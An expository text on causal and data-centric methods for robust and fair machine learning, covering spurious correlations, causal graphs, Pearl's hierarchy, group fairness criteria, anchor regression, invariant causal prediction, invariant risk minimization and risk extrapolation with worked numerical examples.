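# Causal and data-centric approaches to robust and fair machine learning

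## Misleading correlations in training data and how causal graphs describe them

Machine learning models learn patterns from past examples and apply them to new cases. Some patterns hold only in the place or period the examples came from, and some carry unequal treatment of groups of people into the model's decisions. Causal approaches trace these patterns to the process that generated the data, usually with a diagram of which variables affect which others. Data-centric approaches change the training examples, or how training uses them, so that the unwanted patterns no longer help the model.

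A classifier that separates sea turtles from tortoises makes a convenient running example. A biologist would look at the feet, which are webbed and fin-like on a turtle and short and bent on a tortoise. But as *Learning Robust Global Representations* (2019) pointed out, people tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so the background predicts the species too. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a training set holds 1,000 photographs:

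| | Blue background | Other background |
|---|---|---|
| 500 turtles | 450 | 50 |
| 500 tortoises | 50 | 450 |

The rule "blue means turtle" gets 900 of the 1,000 right without using any information about the animal. The background here is a nuisance factor, written Z, which is a variable that affects the input but should not affect the prediction, since a tortoise in front of the sea is still a tortoise. The background's link with the label is a spurious correlation, meaning a dependence that does not come from a causal link between the two and may vanish in other data.

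### Why average error rewards the background

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimize

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x; θ), y)

where the sum runs over n pairs of a photograph x and a label y, f(x; θ) is the model's output, and the loss ℓ measures how far that output lies from the label. Nothing in the formula distinguishes feet from water.

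ERM can favor a model that uses the background even when the model can also recognize feet. Suppose the feet are visible in 800 of the 1,000 photographs, regardless of species and background, and always identify the species when visible. A model that uses only the feet and guesses on the other 200 gets about 900 right, no better than the background rule. A model that uses the feet when they are visible and the background when they are not gets 800 + 180 = 980 right, so ERM favors this mixed model. In a collection with the proportions reversed, where 50 turtles and 450 tortoises have blue behind them, the mixed model gets 820 right, the feet-only model still gets about 900, and the background rule gets 100. The usual test, on held-out photographs from the original collection, would not expose this problem because the mixed model would again score about 98 percent.

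Real classifiers behave this way. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) noted in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* that a classifier that performs well in testing can fail after a slight change to an image's texture or background. In *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, a survey that uses the turtle example throughout, Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023) collected similar cases from earlier work: snow as a cue for telling wolves from huskies, habitat for telling camels from cows, and fishermen for identifying fish. They add that such features are often shallow, meaning that a neural network can learn them in its first few layers or early in training. These examples do not establish how much of a typical model's accuracy depends on such cues.

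Liu and colleagues call their outlook data-centric because they attribute the gap between benchmark and real-world performance to the structure of the data, though they grant that other explanations exist. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) later argued similarly in *Position* that researchers working on making AI systems follow human values concentrate on algorithms and loss functions and often underestimate the role of data.

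A spurious correlation can still be useful for prediction. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of the correlation between the number of storks and the human birth rate. Counting storks may well improve a prediction of births. The same predictor fails when a politician wants to know whether importing storks would produce more babies, because ordinary statistical learning assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, and importing storks changes the distribution. Reasoning about such changes requires a description of how the data came about.

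### Chains, forks and colliders

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and no cycles. Much of what a graph implies about dependence follows from the three ways two variables can connect through a third.

In a chain, the arrows all point the same way, as in species → shape of the feet → outline in the photograph. Species and outline are dependent, since knowing the species helps predict the outline. But among animals with the same shape of feet, knowing the species does not improve the prediction, provided the graph is right and no other path connects species to outline.

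In a fork, arrows point outward from a common cause to two other variables. For example, hot weather raises sales of both ice cream and sunglasses, so the two rise and fall together although neither affects the other, which is called confounding. This dependence disappears if one compares only equally hot days.

In a collider, by contrast, two arrows meet at the middle variable, and the end variables are independent until one fixes that variable's value. For example, the results of two dice are independent, but once we know that their sum is seven, the first die determines the second. When the middle variable is whether a case entered the dataset, selection creates this dependence, which is easy to miss because the excluded cases are not in the data.

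The independences in all three cases follow from the causal Markov assumption. As Schölkopf and colleagues state it, given its direct causes, each variable is independent of its non-descendants (the variables it does not affect, even indirectly). The dependences need a further assumption, faithfulness, which rules out causal influences that cancel exactly.

Both confounding and selection can produce the turtle table. In an example of confounding, a photographer takes 500 pictures at a coast and 500 inland. At the coast, 95 percent of the pictures show a turtle and 95 percent have blue behind the animal. Inland, both figures are 5 percent. Background and species are independent at each site, but pooling the sites gives about 450 turtles on blue because location is a common cause of both. In an example of selection, an archive holds 2,000 pictures, with 500 in each cell of the table, so background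 and species are independent. A picture editor keeps 90 percent of the pictures whose setting looks typical of the animal and 10 percent of the rest. This leaves 450 pictures in each of the two cells with typical settings and 50 in each of the other two.

Counts alone cannot distinguish confounding from selection, but the two need different remedies. Confounding can be handled by recording the site and comparing pictures within it, while handling selection requires knowing something about the editor. Liu and colleagues use "confounder" for any variable that creates a spurious correlation, which covers both cases. Elsewhere the word often means only a common cause, and that narrower use is safer when choosing a remedy.

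One could object that the link between species and background in this example is causal, because a sea turtle's biology determines its habitat, which in turn determines the background. Liu and colleagues instead treat the link as a product of data collection, because it would change if the pictures came from other places, or from cartoons and paintings in which any animal can have any background. Under either view, the background is unreliable for identifying an animal outside its habitat.

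### Seeing, doing and imagining

A graph shows which variables affect which. A structural causal model adds an equation and a noise term that produce each variable from its direct causes. Liu and colleagues' model of the turtle photographs amounts to this, with C for the animal's bodily features, Z for the background, X for the photograph and Y for the label:

- C = noise₁ and Z = noise₂, where the two noise terms are dependent
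- X = f(C, Z, noise₃)
- Y = g(C, noise₄)

The dependence between noise₁ and noise₂ represents whatever made turtles and blue water correlated. The graph has no arrow from Z to the label, but Z still predicts the label through C.

These equations let us distinguish three kinds of question. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged them in a hierarchy, and *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives that hierarchy a full mathematical treatment.

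The associational level concerns what can be inferred about one variable from another. For example, the table shows that 450 of the 500 pictures with a blue background show a turtle, so the probability of a turtle given a blue background is 0.9.

The interventional level describes what happens when someone changes the system. If a technician replaced every background with blue, the probability that a picture from the set shows a turtle would be 0.5, because changing the background does not change which animal is in the picture. Formally, an intervention replaces the equation for a variable with a constant, written do(Z = blue). So P(turtle | Z = blue) is 0.9 while P(turtle | do(Z = blue)) is 0.5, and the difference is the spurious part of the association.

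The counterfactual level concerns how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different. For example, suppose a classifier labeled a tortoise photographed against the sea as a turtle. Would it have done so if the same animal, in the same pose and light, had stood on sand? To answer this, one infers the noise terms from what actually happened (abduction), replaces the equation for the background (action), and recomputes the photograph and the classifier's output (prediction).

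A correlation can differ from the causal effect in sign as well as in size. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a medical example in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients tend to develop hypertension, and doctors usually prescribe a certain drug for hypertension. Of the patients who take the drug, 74 percent survive, compared with 32 percent of those who do not. But the treated patients are mostly resistant ones, who would have done well anyway. If everyone received the drug, 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if nobody did. The drug is therefore harmful on average, although the raw comparison makes it look beneficial. Of the untreated patients who died, about 2 percent would have lived with the drug. No experiment could measure this counterfactual figure directly, because nobody can go back and treat patients who have already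 died.

Each step up the hierarchy needs more information. According to *3 layer causal hierarchy*, interventional probabilities can come from randomized trials or be calculated from a causal graph with probabilities, while counterfactual probabilities require structural equations or at least some of their properties. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost never determine the answers at higher levels. More photographs of the same kind would therefore make the 0.9 more precise but, without assumptions, would not help estimate the 0.5. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) likewise write in *Causal Inference* that studying interventions requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. Some of these assumptions have testable consequences, but data typically do not identify a single graph.

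### Predicting from causes and predicting from effects

A classifier need not predict in the direction of the arrows in a causal graph. Schölkopf and colleagues call prediction causal when the inputs are causes of the label, and anticausal when the inputs are its effects. Using a DNA sequence to predict how a cell will splice a gene is causal. Reading a handwritten digit is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the hand movement that produces the image.

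The distinction matters because Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism that turns causes into effects, P(effect | cause), contains no information about the distribution of causes, P(cause), and vice versa. For instance, the splicing machinery may work the same way in species whose genomes differ. P(effect) and P(cause | effect) usually do contain information about each other, because both depend on the mechanism and on P(cause).

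Causal direction should also affect whether unlabeled data helps a classifier. Semi-supervised learning uses unlabeled inputs to learn more about P(X), in the hope that this improves the estimate of P(Y | X). In causal prediction, P(X) should carry no information about P(Y | X), so the extra inputs should not help. In anticausal prediction they may help, for instance because images of the same digit form clusters. Schölkopf and colleagues reanalyzed results from three earlier studies and found them consistent with this pattern, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results for natural language processing. This is decent support for a claim about direction, though the reanalysis depends on someone deciding what causes what in each dataset.

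Many tasks involve predicting a target from both its causes and its effects. A doctor, for example, diagnoses a disease using risk factors, which are among its causes, and test results, which are among its effects. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) analyzes this case. All the useful information in unlabeled records is in how the effects vary given the causes, which here means how test results differ among patients with the same risk factors. Unlabeled records are therefore useless if they contain only risk factors, and the task reduces to the anticausal case if they contain only test results.

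In the turtle example, the causal direction depends on what the label means. If the label is the animal's species, the task is anticausal, because the species affects how the picture looks. If the label is what an annotator wrote after looking at the picture, the task is causal, because the picture affects the label. Liu and colleagues use the annotator's label in their introduction, but in their main graph the animal's body causes both the photograph and the label. All of these graphs are defensible, but results about one do not automatically apply to another. The causal direction also affects which changes of setting a predictor can handle.

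### Fairness between groups

If "hired" replaces "turtle" and "man" replaces "blue background", the turtle table becomes a hiring record. ERM would learn to use sex for the same reason it learned to use water. Sex is a protected attribute here, written A, which means a personal characteristic that fairness rules cover. Liu and colleagues describe two ways models treat groups unfairly. In outcome discrimination, the model uses the protected attribute to predict, as when it associates ethnicity with salary. In quality disparity, the model performs poorly for people whom the data represent poorly, as when a face recognition model trained on Caucasian faces works less well on Asian ones.

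Three group criteria make "unfair" precise. Let Ŷ be the prediction, Y the true label, and a and b two groups.

- Demographic parity: the prediction is independent of A, so P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).
- Equalized odds: the prediction is independent of A given the label, so P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b) for y = 0 and y = 1.
- Calibration: the label is independent of A given the prediction, so P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = b) for every prediction ŷ.

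Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration can conflict. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in group a and 30 in group b would repay. The lender's model satisfies equalized odds because, in both groups, it approves 80 percent of those who would repay and 20 percent of those who would not. It then approves 56 people from group a and 38 from group b, which violates demographic parity. Of those approved, 86 percent repay in group a and 63 percent in group b, which violates calibration. Even a perfect predictor, which satisfies equalized odds and calibration, would violate demographic parity because it would approve 60 people from group a and 30 from group b.

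All three criteria belong to the associational level, since one can check them from a table of predictions, labels and groups. They do not show why the groups differ. Whether a given applicant would have received the loan as a member of the other group is a counterfactual question, and answering it requires a causal model.

### A few formulas for four problems

The main claim of Liu and colleagues' survey is that researchers in four areas, working mostly independently, arrived at the same few formulas. Each formula modifies empirical risk minimization (ERM). The four areas are robustness to new settings, adversarial robustness, interpretability and fairness. Adversarial robustness is resistance to tiny, deliberate changes to an input, such as noise that makes a classifier label a panda a "gibbon" even though the image looks the same to a person.

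A penalty is one such alteration. A side model h tries to recover some variable d from r(x), the main model's internal representation of the input, and the main model gains when h fails:

(1/n) Σ [ ℓ(f(x; θ), y) − λ ℓ(h(r(x)), d) ]

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The same equation applies to different choices of d. In the turtle example, d could be the background. In work on generalizing to new settings, d is the domain an example comes from, and in work on fairness, it is the protected attribute.

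Augmentation trains on altered copies instead. Write x(z) for the photograph x with background z, and average the loss over backgrounds drawn without regard to the animal:

(1/n) Σ E[ ℓ(f(x(z); θ), y) ]

If half of all backgrounds are blue, half of each species now appears on blue, and the rule "blue means turtle" is right only half the time.

When the possible alterations are too many to average over, training can use the most damaging one:

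(1/n) Σ max ℓ(f(x′; θ), y), taken over every x′ within a distance ε of x

The largest loss is never smaller than the average, so reducing it also limits the average. Defenses against adversarial noise usually work by reducing the largest loss. Any of the three formulas can also include weights on individual examples, as in much of the work on underrepresented groups.

The link to Pearl's hierarchy is clearest for augmentation. In the original photographs, 90 percent of turtles appear against blue backgrounds. Shuffling the backgrounds changes this to 50 percent for either animal, which is the distribution one would get by intervening on the animal without changing how often each background occurs. Liu and colleagues therefore compare augmentation to a randomized trial. They also derive the same training objective at the counterfactual level, where each altered copy shows what a particular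 photograph would have been with another background, so one formula can correspond to more than one level. They classify penalties as interventions too, because training acts on the model's internal features. This is a looser reading, since penalties don't set the value of any variable in the process that produced the photographs.

The shared formula fits interpretability least well. There it is used to explain a trained model, by searching within a constraint for the altered input that most changes some measure of the model's output, whereas the other versions are used to train a model. Liu and colleagues concede that the interpretability version gives less mathematical guidance than the rest. They also found no attempt to build a single model with all four properties, so it remains unclear whether solving one problem helps with another that shares its formula. A later survey by Han, Yao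 and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, lists causal learning and reasoning as a topic alongside jailbreak prompts, watermarking and hallucination.

Each of these formulas needs someone to choose d, the set of backgrounds or the permitted distance, because the data do not determine it. Liu and colleagues say this explicitly, and they put "causal" and "spurious" in quotation marks when describing the features a model should and should not use. They give an example in which two different boundaries separate triangles from circles equally well in training, and the better boundary depends on the setting in which people will use the model. Similarly, a researcher mapping habitats from animal photographs would call the water the signal and the turtle the distraction. In fairness problems, the preferred features need not be causes in the ordinary sense. A protected attribute may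 influence whether someone repays a loan, for example through wages, but a lender may still have to ignore it.

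## Why predictors built on causes should survive a change of setting

When a classifier is trained on photographs from one coast and used on photographs from another, the backgrounds may change, but sea turtles still have flippers and cameras still work the same way. The causal argument for robustness generalizes this observation into an assumption about structural causal models called modularity. Under this assumption, each equation describes a separate mechanism, and a distribution shift (a difference between the training data and the data encountered in use) replaces some equations and leaves the others unchanged.

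In terms of probabilities, a causal graph splits the joint distribution of the variables into one factor per variable:

P(v₁, …, vₖ) = P(v₁ | direct causes of v₁) × … × P(vₖ | direct causes of vₖ)

Under modularity, moving to a new environment (a setting such as a hospital, year or country, with its own data distribution) changes only a few of these factors. If we know which ones, we can work out what a model can still rely on. The assumption could be false. A new hospital might differ from the old one in every respect, and then the old data would be of little use.

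### Kinds of shift as changes to mechanisms

The usual names for shifts refer to probabilities, so they need translating into mechanisms. Below, X is the inputs, Y is the label and Z is a nuisance factor such as the background.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | Annotators label pictures from a new camera by the old standards |
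| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | People write more 7s, in the same handwriting |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | Nothing in particular | Annotators adopt a new definition of "turtle" |
| Correlation shift | The dependence between Y and Z | The other mechanisms, including P(X given Y and Z) | Tortoises start to appear on beaches |

Covariate shift fits causal prediction, where the inputs X cause the label Y, because the mechanism that produces X changes while the mechanism that produces Y from X stays the same. Label shift fits anticausal prediction, where the label causes the inputs, because P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | X) is proportional to P(X | Y)P(Y), so label shift usually changes P(Y | X) too. For example, if people start writing more 7s, a smudge that could be a 1 or a 7 becomes more likely to be a 7.

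"Concept shift" is the least informative name in the table, because P(Y | X) can change for different reasons. Y's own mechanism may change, as with the new definition, or it may stay fixed while something else in the graph changes. For example, when the feet are out of view, a blue background suggests a turtle in the original photograph collection but a tortoise in the one with reversed proportions, even though turtles look the same in both.

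*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) derives several of these shifts from a single change. In its model, core factors (the animal) and non-core factors (the background, the pose) together produce the image, and the core factors alone produce the label. Only the joint distribution of core and non-core factors differs between environments. That difference can alter P(X), P(Y | X) and the correlation between the label and the background together. A method that assumes a fixed P(Y | X) therefore makes a stronger assumption than one that assumes a fixed mechanism for Y.

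### A cause, an effect and a changing slope

A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose

- Y = X1 + noise
- X2 = sY + noise

where X1 and both noises are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. X1 is a cause of Y and X2 is an effect. The slope s belongs to X2's mechanism and differs between environments. All the training data come from an environment where s = 1.

The causal predictor is simply X1. Its error is Y's noise, so its average squared error is 1 whatever s is. A regression on both features does better in training. At s = 1, the difference X2 − X1 is the sum of the two noises, and since they have equal variance, the best guess at Y's noise is half that sum. This gives the predictor X1 + (X2 − X1)/2, or (X1 + X2)/2. Its squared error in an environment with slope s is

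[(1 − s)² + (2 − s)² + 1] / 4

| Slope s | Error of X1 | Error of (X1 + X2)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 1 (training) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 |

The all-features predictor, which also uses the effect, beats the causal predictor when the slope s is between about 0.38 and 2.62, and at s = 1.5 it is even more accurate than in training. Outside that range it does worse than the causal predictor, and its error can grow without limit. The case for causal prediction therefore depends on how far the slope might move.

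### The worst-case guarantee

Among all linear predictors, the one with the causal coefficients has the smallest worst-case expected squared error over all interventions on the features. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) state this result in *Anchor regression* and credit it to earlier work by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues.

Suppose Y = f(direct causes) + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and variance σ². Interventions on the features do not change this equation, so predicting with f gives an error of σ² in every environment. Any other predictor g must differ from f at some feature values x. An intervention that sets the features to x produces Y = f(x) + noise, so g's error is σ² + (g(x) − f(x))², which is larger than σ². In the example, if an intervention sets X1 to 0 and X2 to 10, (X1 + X2)/2 predicts 5 while Y averages 0, so the error is 1 + 25 = 26.

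Obtaining f by regressing Y on its causes requires observing all of them. If a hidden variable affects both X1 and Y, the regression coefficient on X1 mixes the effect of X1 with that of the hidden variable. The training data must also cover the relevant values of the causes. Zhang and colleagues' version of the guarantee applies only where the core factors in the new environment already occurred in training, and *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) likewise limits it to interventions within the range of the training inputs. A linear model can extrapolate beyond that range if the true relationship is linear.

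The mechanism that generates Y must also stay the same. If it changes, the causal predictor can have a larger error than a predictor that also uses X2. Suppose the new environment has Y = 2X1 + noise, with s still equal to 1. The error of X1 rises to 2, but the error of (X1 + X2)/2 is only 0.75, because X2 is an effect of Y and so carries information about how Y has changed.

The causes of Y also need not be the best set of features when some mechanisms are known not to change. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) restates the guarantee for any set S of features for which P(Y | features in S) is the same across environments. Regression on S then minimizes the worst squared error over all distributions that share this conditional probability. The paper also gives conditions under which the best predictor uses the stable blanket, roughly the most informative features that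 the possible interventions cannot make misleading. This set can include effects of Y, so X2 is worth keeping if the slope s will never change.

### Protection against shifts of limited size

Real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large, and the causal predictor pays for its protection with higher error in ordinary conditions. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proposed anchor regression as a compromise. It needs an anchor, A, which is a variable from outside the system that makes the training data vary, such as the hospital or laboratory batch a record came from. Let r = Y − Xb be the error of a linear predictor with coefficients b. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimizes

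E[(r − r̄)²] + γ E[r̄²]

where r̄ is the part of r that A predicts linearly. When A is the hospital, r̄ is the average error in each hospital. The weight γ therefore sets how much systematic error in a hospital counts against the predictor, compared with scatter within hospitals. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the solution approaches the instrumental variables estimate from econometrics, which equals the causal coefficients if A affects Y only through X and has no link with any hidden common cause.

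Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, this objective equals the largest expected squared error over a set of additive shifts. These shifts are in the directions in which the anchor moved the variables during training, and are at most √γ times as large as those seen in training.

One of their examples has a hidden variable H that affects both X and Y. The anchor A is +1 or −1 at random, X = A + H + noise, and Y = X + 2H + noise, with H and the noises all of variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1. Least squares gives 1.67, because X also serves as a clue to H. Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 1.29. If a new environment replaces A with a fixed shift, the equations imply these squared errors:

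| Shift in X | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5 |

Anchor regression predicts better than both least squares and the causal coefficient when the shift is between about 1.5 and 3.5, so it suits someone who expects shifts of that size. Least squares does better than anchor regression at smaller shifts, and the causal coefficient does better at larger ones.

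The direction of the shift matters too. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden variable H instead of X, the causal coefficient did worse than both least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift. Its guarantee covers interventions on the features, and H is not a feature. The theorem for anchor regression covers additive shifts, so it does not apply when a slope changes, as s does in the earlier example.

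*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Wit, 2026) is later work that keeps this compromise under weaker assumptions. It compares two environments and derives a closed-form estimator that also starts from least squares and moves toward a more robust limit. The estimator's prediction guarantees require only that the training data have finite variances, but interpreting its coefficients as causal effects requires additional invariance assumptions.

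### Searching for causes by comparing environments

Everything so far takes the causes as known, or at least supplies an anchor. Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2016, tries to find the causes from data. If interventions leave Y's mechanism alone, a regression of Y on all its causes should leave the same errors in every environment. The method reverses this reasoning:

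1. For each subset of the features, regress Y on that subset.
2. Test whether the leftover errors have the same distribution in all environments.
3. Report the features that belong to every subset that passes.

With cause X1 and effect X2 from the earlier example, the variances of the leftover errors are as follows.

| Features used | s = 1 | s = 0 | s = 0, and X1 has variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
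| None | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.67 | 2 | 5 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing the first two environments eliminates both subsets that contain X2. The empty subset and {X1} both pass, since nothing has happened to Y itself. They share no feature, so the method reports no causes. If the third environment replaces the second, only {X1} passes, and the method reports X1. The method deliberately reports only features that appear in every passing subset. This makes it unlikely to report a non-cause, but likely to miss real causes when the environments are too similar.

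Searching every subset of features quickly becomes impractical, since twenty features already have about a million subsets. The test also fails if the amount of noise in Y differs between environments, even when the causes act the same way everywhere. In an image, the features are pixels, and no subset of pixels is "the feet", so the method has no subset to find.

### Invariant risk minimization

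Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, set out to extend the idea to images and neural networks. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) learns a representation Φ(x), a transformation of the input that could in principle keep the feet and discard the water. The requirement is that a single classifier w on top of Φ is the best possible one in every training environment at once. Writing Rₑ for the average loss in environment e, the objective is

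minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w minimizing Rₑ(w′ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w′, for every e

For squared error and the usual classification loss, the constraint means that the expected label given Φ(x) is the same in all environments. Suppose 80 percent of cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90 percent in another's. If Φ retains the background, the best classifier gives grass a different weight in each country, which violates the constraint. The constraint is weaker than requiring the whole distribution of errors to match, so IRM allows the noise in Y to vary between environments.

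The constraint contains an optimization problem of its own for every environment, which makes it hard to train with. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, in which Φ outputs the prediction directly:

minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ]

Here w is a number that multiplies the prediction. If the slope is zero in an environment, scaling all predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss there. The weight λ balances this penalty against accuracy.

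Their main demonstration is Colored MNIST, made from a standard set of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, but the experimenters flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that identified every digit correctly would score 75 percent. They then color each image red or green to match its noisy label, except in 20 percent of images in one training environment, 10 percent in the other, and 90 percent in the test environment. A model that relies on color therefore does better than one that relies on shape in training, but does very badly in the test environment.

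| Training method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimization (ERM) | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on gray images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The hyperparameter settings behind this striking result were chosen partly using the test environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues tried many random settings for IRM and kept the one with the best worst-case accuracy across all three environments. When Kamath and colleagues reran the experiment with squared error, IRM still beat ERM across random settings, but choosing the settings from the training environments alone would have selected a model notably worse than one that always outputs zero.

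Arjovsky and colleagues also describe a large class of problems where IRM may help little. When the labels record annotators' judgments of the pictures, the task is causal and P(Y | X) should be the same everywhere, so ERM already targets an invariant relationship. It can still fail if there is too little data, the model is too small or the inputs are unfamiliar. The choice of method therefore depends on how the labels were produced.

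### Making errors equal across environments

Risk extrapolation, which Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, replaces the condition on classifiers with a condition on average losses. Its simpler form, V-REx, minimizes

Σₑ Rₑ + β · variance of the losses R₁, …, Rₘ

A large β can raise the loss in the easiest environments, and Colored MNIST illustrates why this helps. A color-only rule is wrong on 20 percent of images in one training environment and 10 percent in the other. Because the environments differ only in how often color mismatches the label, a model's test loss is exactly eight times its loss in the 20 percent environment minus seven times its loss in the 10 percent one. The same formula gives the color rule a test error of 8 × 20 − 7 × 10 = 90 percent. If a model's two training losses are equal, its test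 loss equals them too.

Ordinary worst-case training, which minimizes the largest loss among the training environments, protects only against mixtures of those environments with positive weights. It scored 22.3 percent on the Colored MNIST test. MM-REx, the other form of risk extrapolation, allows negative weights down to a chosen limit and scored 66.1 percent, while V-REx scored 68.7 percent. Like IRM's score, these depend on settings tuned on the test environment.

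Krueger and colleagues also prove that equal losses can identify causes in a linear model. If the training environments include three distinct interventions on every feature, only the causal coefficients give equal squared error in every environment. The theorem requires that the features include all of Y's causes, that the interventions do not change Y's mechanism, and that Y is equally noisy at every input. The last condition is a weakness, because if Y is noisier in one hospital, the causal predictor has unequal errors and the penalty pushes the model away from it. In simulations with this kind of unequal noise, IRM succeeded and V-REx did poorly.

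V-REx did better than IRM on versions of Colored MNIST where the mix of digits or shades also changed between environments. In the hardest versions, IRM never beat chance in a search over 340 random settings, and V-REx did so in only 2 to 24 percent of trials. Neither method reliably improves on ERM on standard benchmarks (see the next section). Krueger and colleagues point out that equal loss across groups of people has been proposed as a definition of fairness, so the same penalty can serve robustness or fairness.

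### How many environments does it take?

Two environments were enough for Colored MNIST, but IRM can need more even in the example with X1 and X2. If the training environments have s = 1 and s = 0.5, the best linear prediction of Y from X2 alone is (2/3)X2 in both. A representation that keeps the effect, X2, and drops the cause, X1, therefore satisfies IRM's constraint. Its squared errors are 2/3 and 4/3, which average 1, the same as the causal predictor's, so IRM's objective has the same value for both predictors. But at s = −1, the squared error of (2/3)X2 is 6.

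V-REx would reject (2/3)X2 because its error differs between the two training environments. But it would not reject X1 + (2/3)X2, which has an error of 1 in both, just as X1 does, and an error of about 3.7 at s = −1. Adding a third training environment with s = 0 would rule out both (2/3)X2 and X1 + (2/3)X2.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear problems, about d − r + d/r sufficiently diverse environments guarantee that invariance in training carries over to all other environments. Here d is the number of observed features and r is the rank of the representation, roughly the number of independent combinations of features it retains. The formula gives three environments for d = 2 and r = 1, but thousands for an image with thousands of pixels, unless r is close to d.

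Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found exactly how many environments IRM needs in a simple kind of classification problem. The label is +1 or −1. Invariant features cluster around one center for each label, and the centers are the same in every environment. Environmental features also cluster, but their centers change between environments. The input is an invertible function of both kinds of features. When that function is linear and there are dₑ environmental features, the best invariant predictor solves IRM's objective if and only if there are more than dₑ environments.

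The proof for too few environments constructs a combination of environmental features that the best classifier would use in the same way in every training environment. Each environment contributes one equation, and the combination has dₑ unknown weights, so a solution exists if there are at most dₑ environments and the centers are linearly independent. A predictor that adds this combination to the invariant features passes IRM's test and has lower loss than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects it or a similar predictor. If the environmental features are informative enough, a predictor that uses them alone can pass the test and have lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

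For nonlinear functions, the result is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that ignores the environmental features near the training centers, where nearly all the training data lie, and behaves like ERM everywhere else. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as dₑ grows, so with realistic amounts of data it would look almost perfectly invariant. In an environment far enough from the training environments, it makes the same predictions as ERM on nearly all inputs. If the correlations there are strong and reversed, it is wrong more than 97 percent of the time. The construction proves that such a model exists and scores well, but not that ordinary training would find it, though nothing in the objective would rule it out. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their theorems to similar objectives, including V-REx's variance penalty.

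### When the penalty misses the invariance

Kamath and colleagues identified a failure that more environments may not cure. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for color. In their version, shape matches the label 90 percent of the time in every environment, and color matches it 80 percent of the time in one training environment and 75 percent in the other. In the test environment color matches only 10 percent of the time. They then computed the exact solutions, with no sampling error, and measured half the squared error:

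| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, linear version behind IRMv1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The full constraint works as intended, but the linear version produces a predictor that relies on color even more than ERM's does. For squared error, the linear version requires only that E[(Φ − Y)Φ] = 0 in each environment, and some non-invariant predictors also satisfy this equation. Kamath and colleagues found four solutions that share the problem's symmetry. Two of them are not invariant in the full sense, and one of these two has the lowest training loss. Adding training environments does not change this result as long as color matches the label more than 72 percent of the time in each one.

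Neural networks trained on the corresponding images performed better than the theory predicts. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, so the penalty neither helped nor hurt in that experiment.

The linear version is also fragile when its constraint must hold exactly. In another two-bit problem, Kamath and colleagues changed the match rates of three training environments by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error. The method had found a good invariant predictor before the change, but afterward the only predictor that satisfied the constraint always output zero. IRMv1 avoids this collapse if λ is not too large, but there was no principled way to choose λ.

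Even the full version of IRM can select a poor predictor when several are invariant. An invariant predictor's output means the same thing in every environment, but its loss can still vary between them. Kamath and colleagues give a case where the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss has a higher worst-case loss than another invariant predictor.

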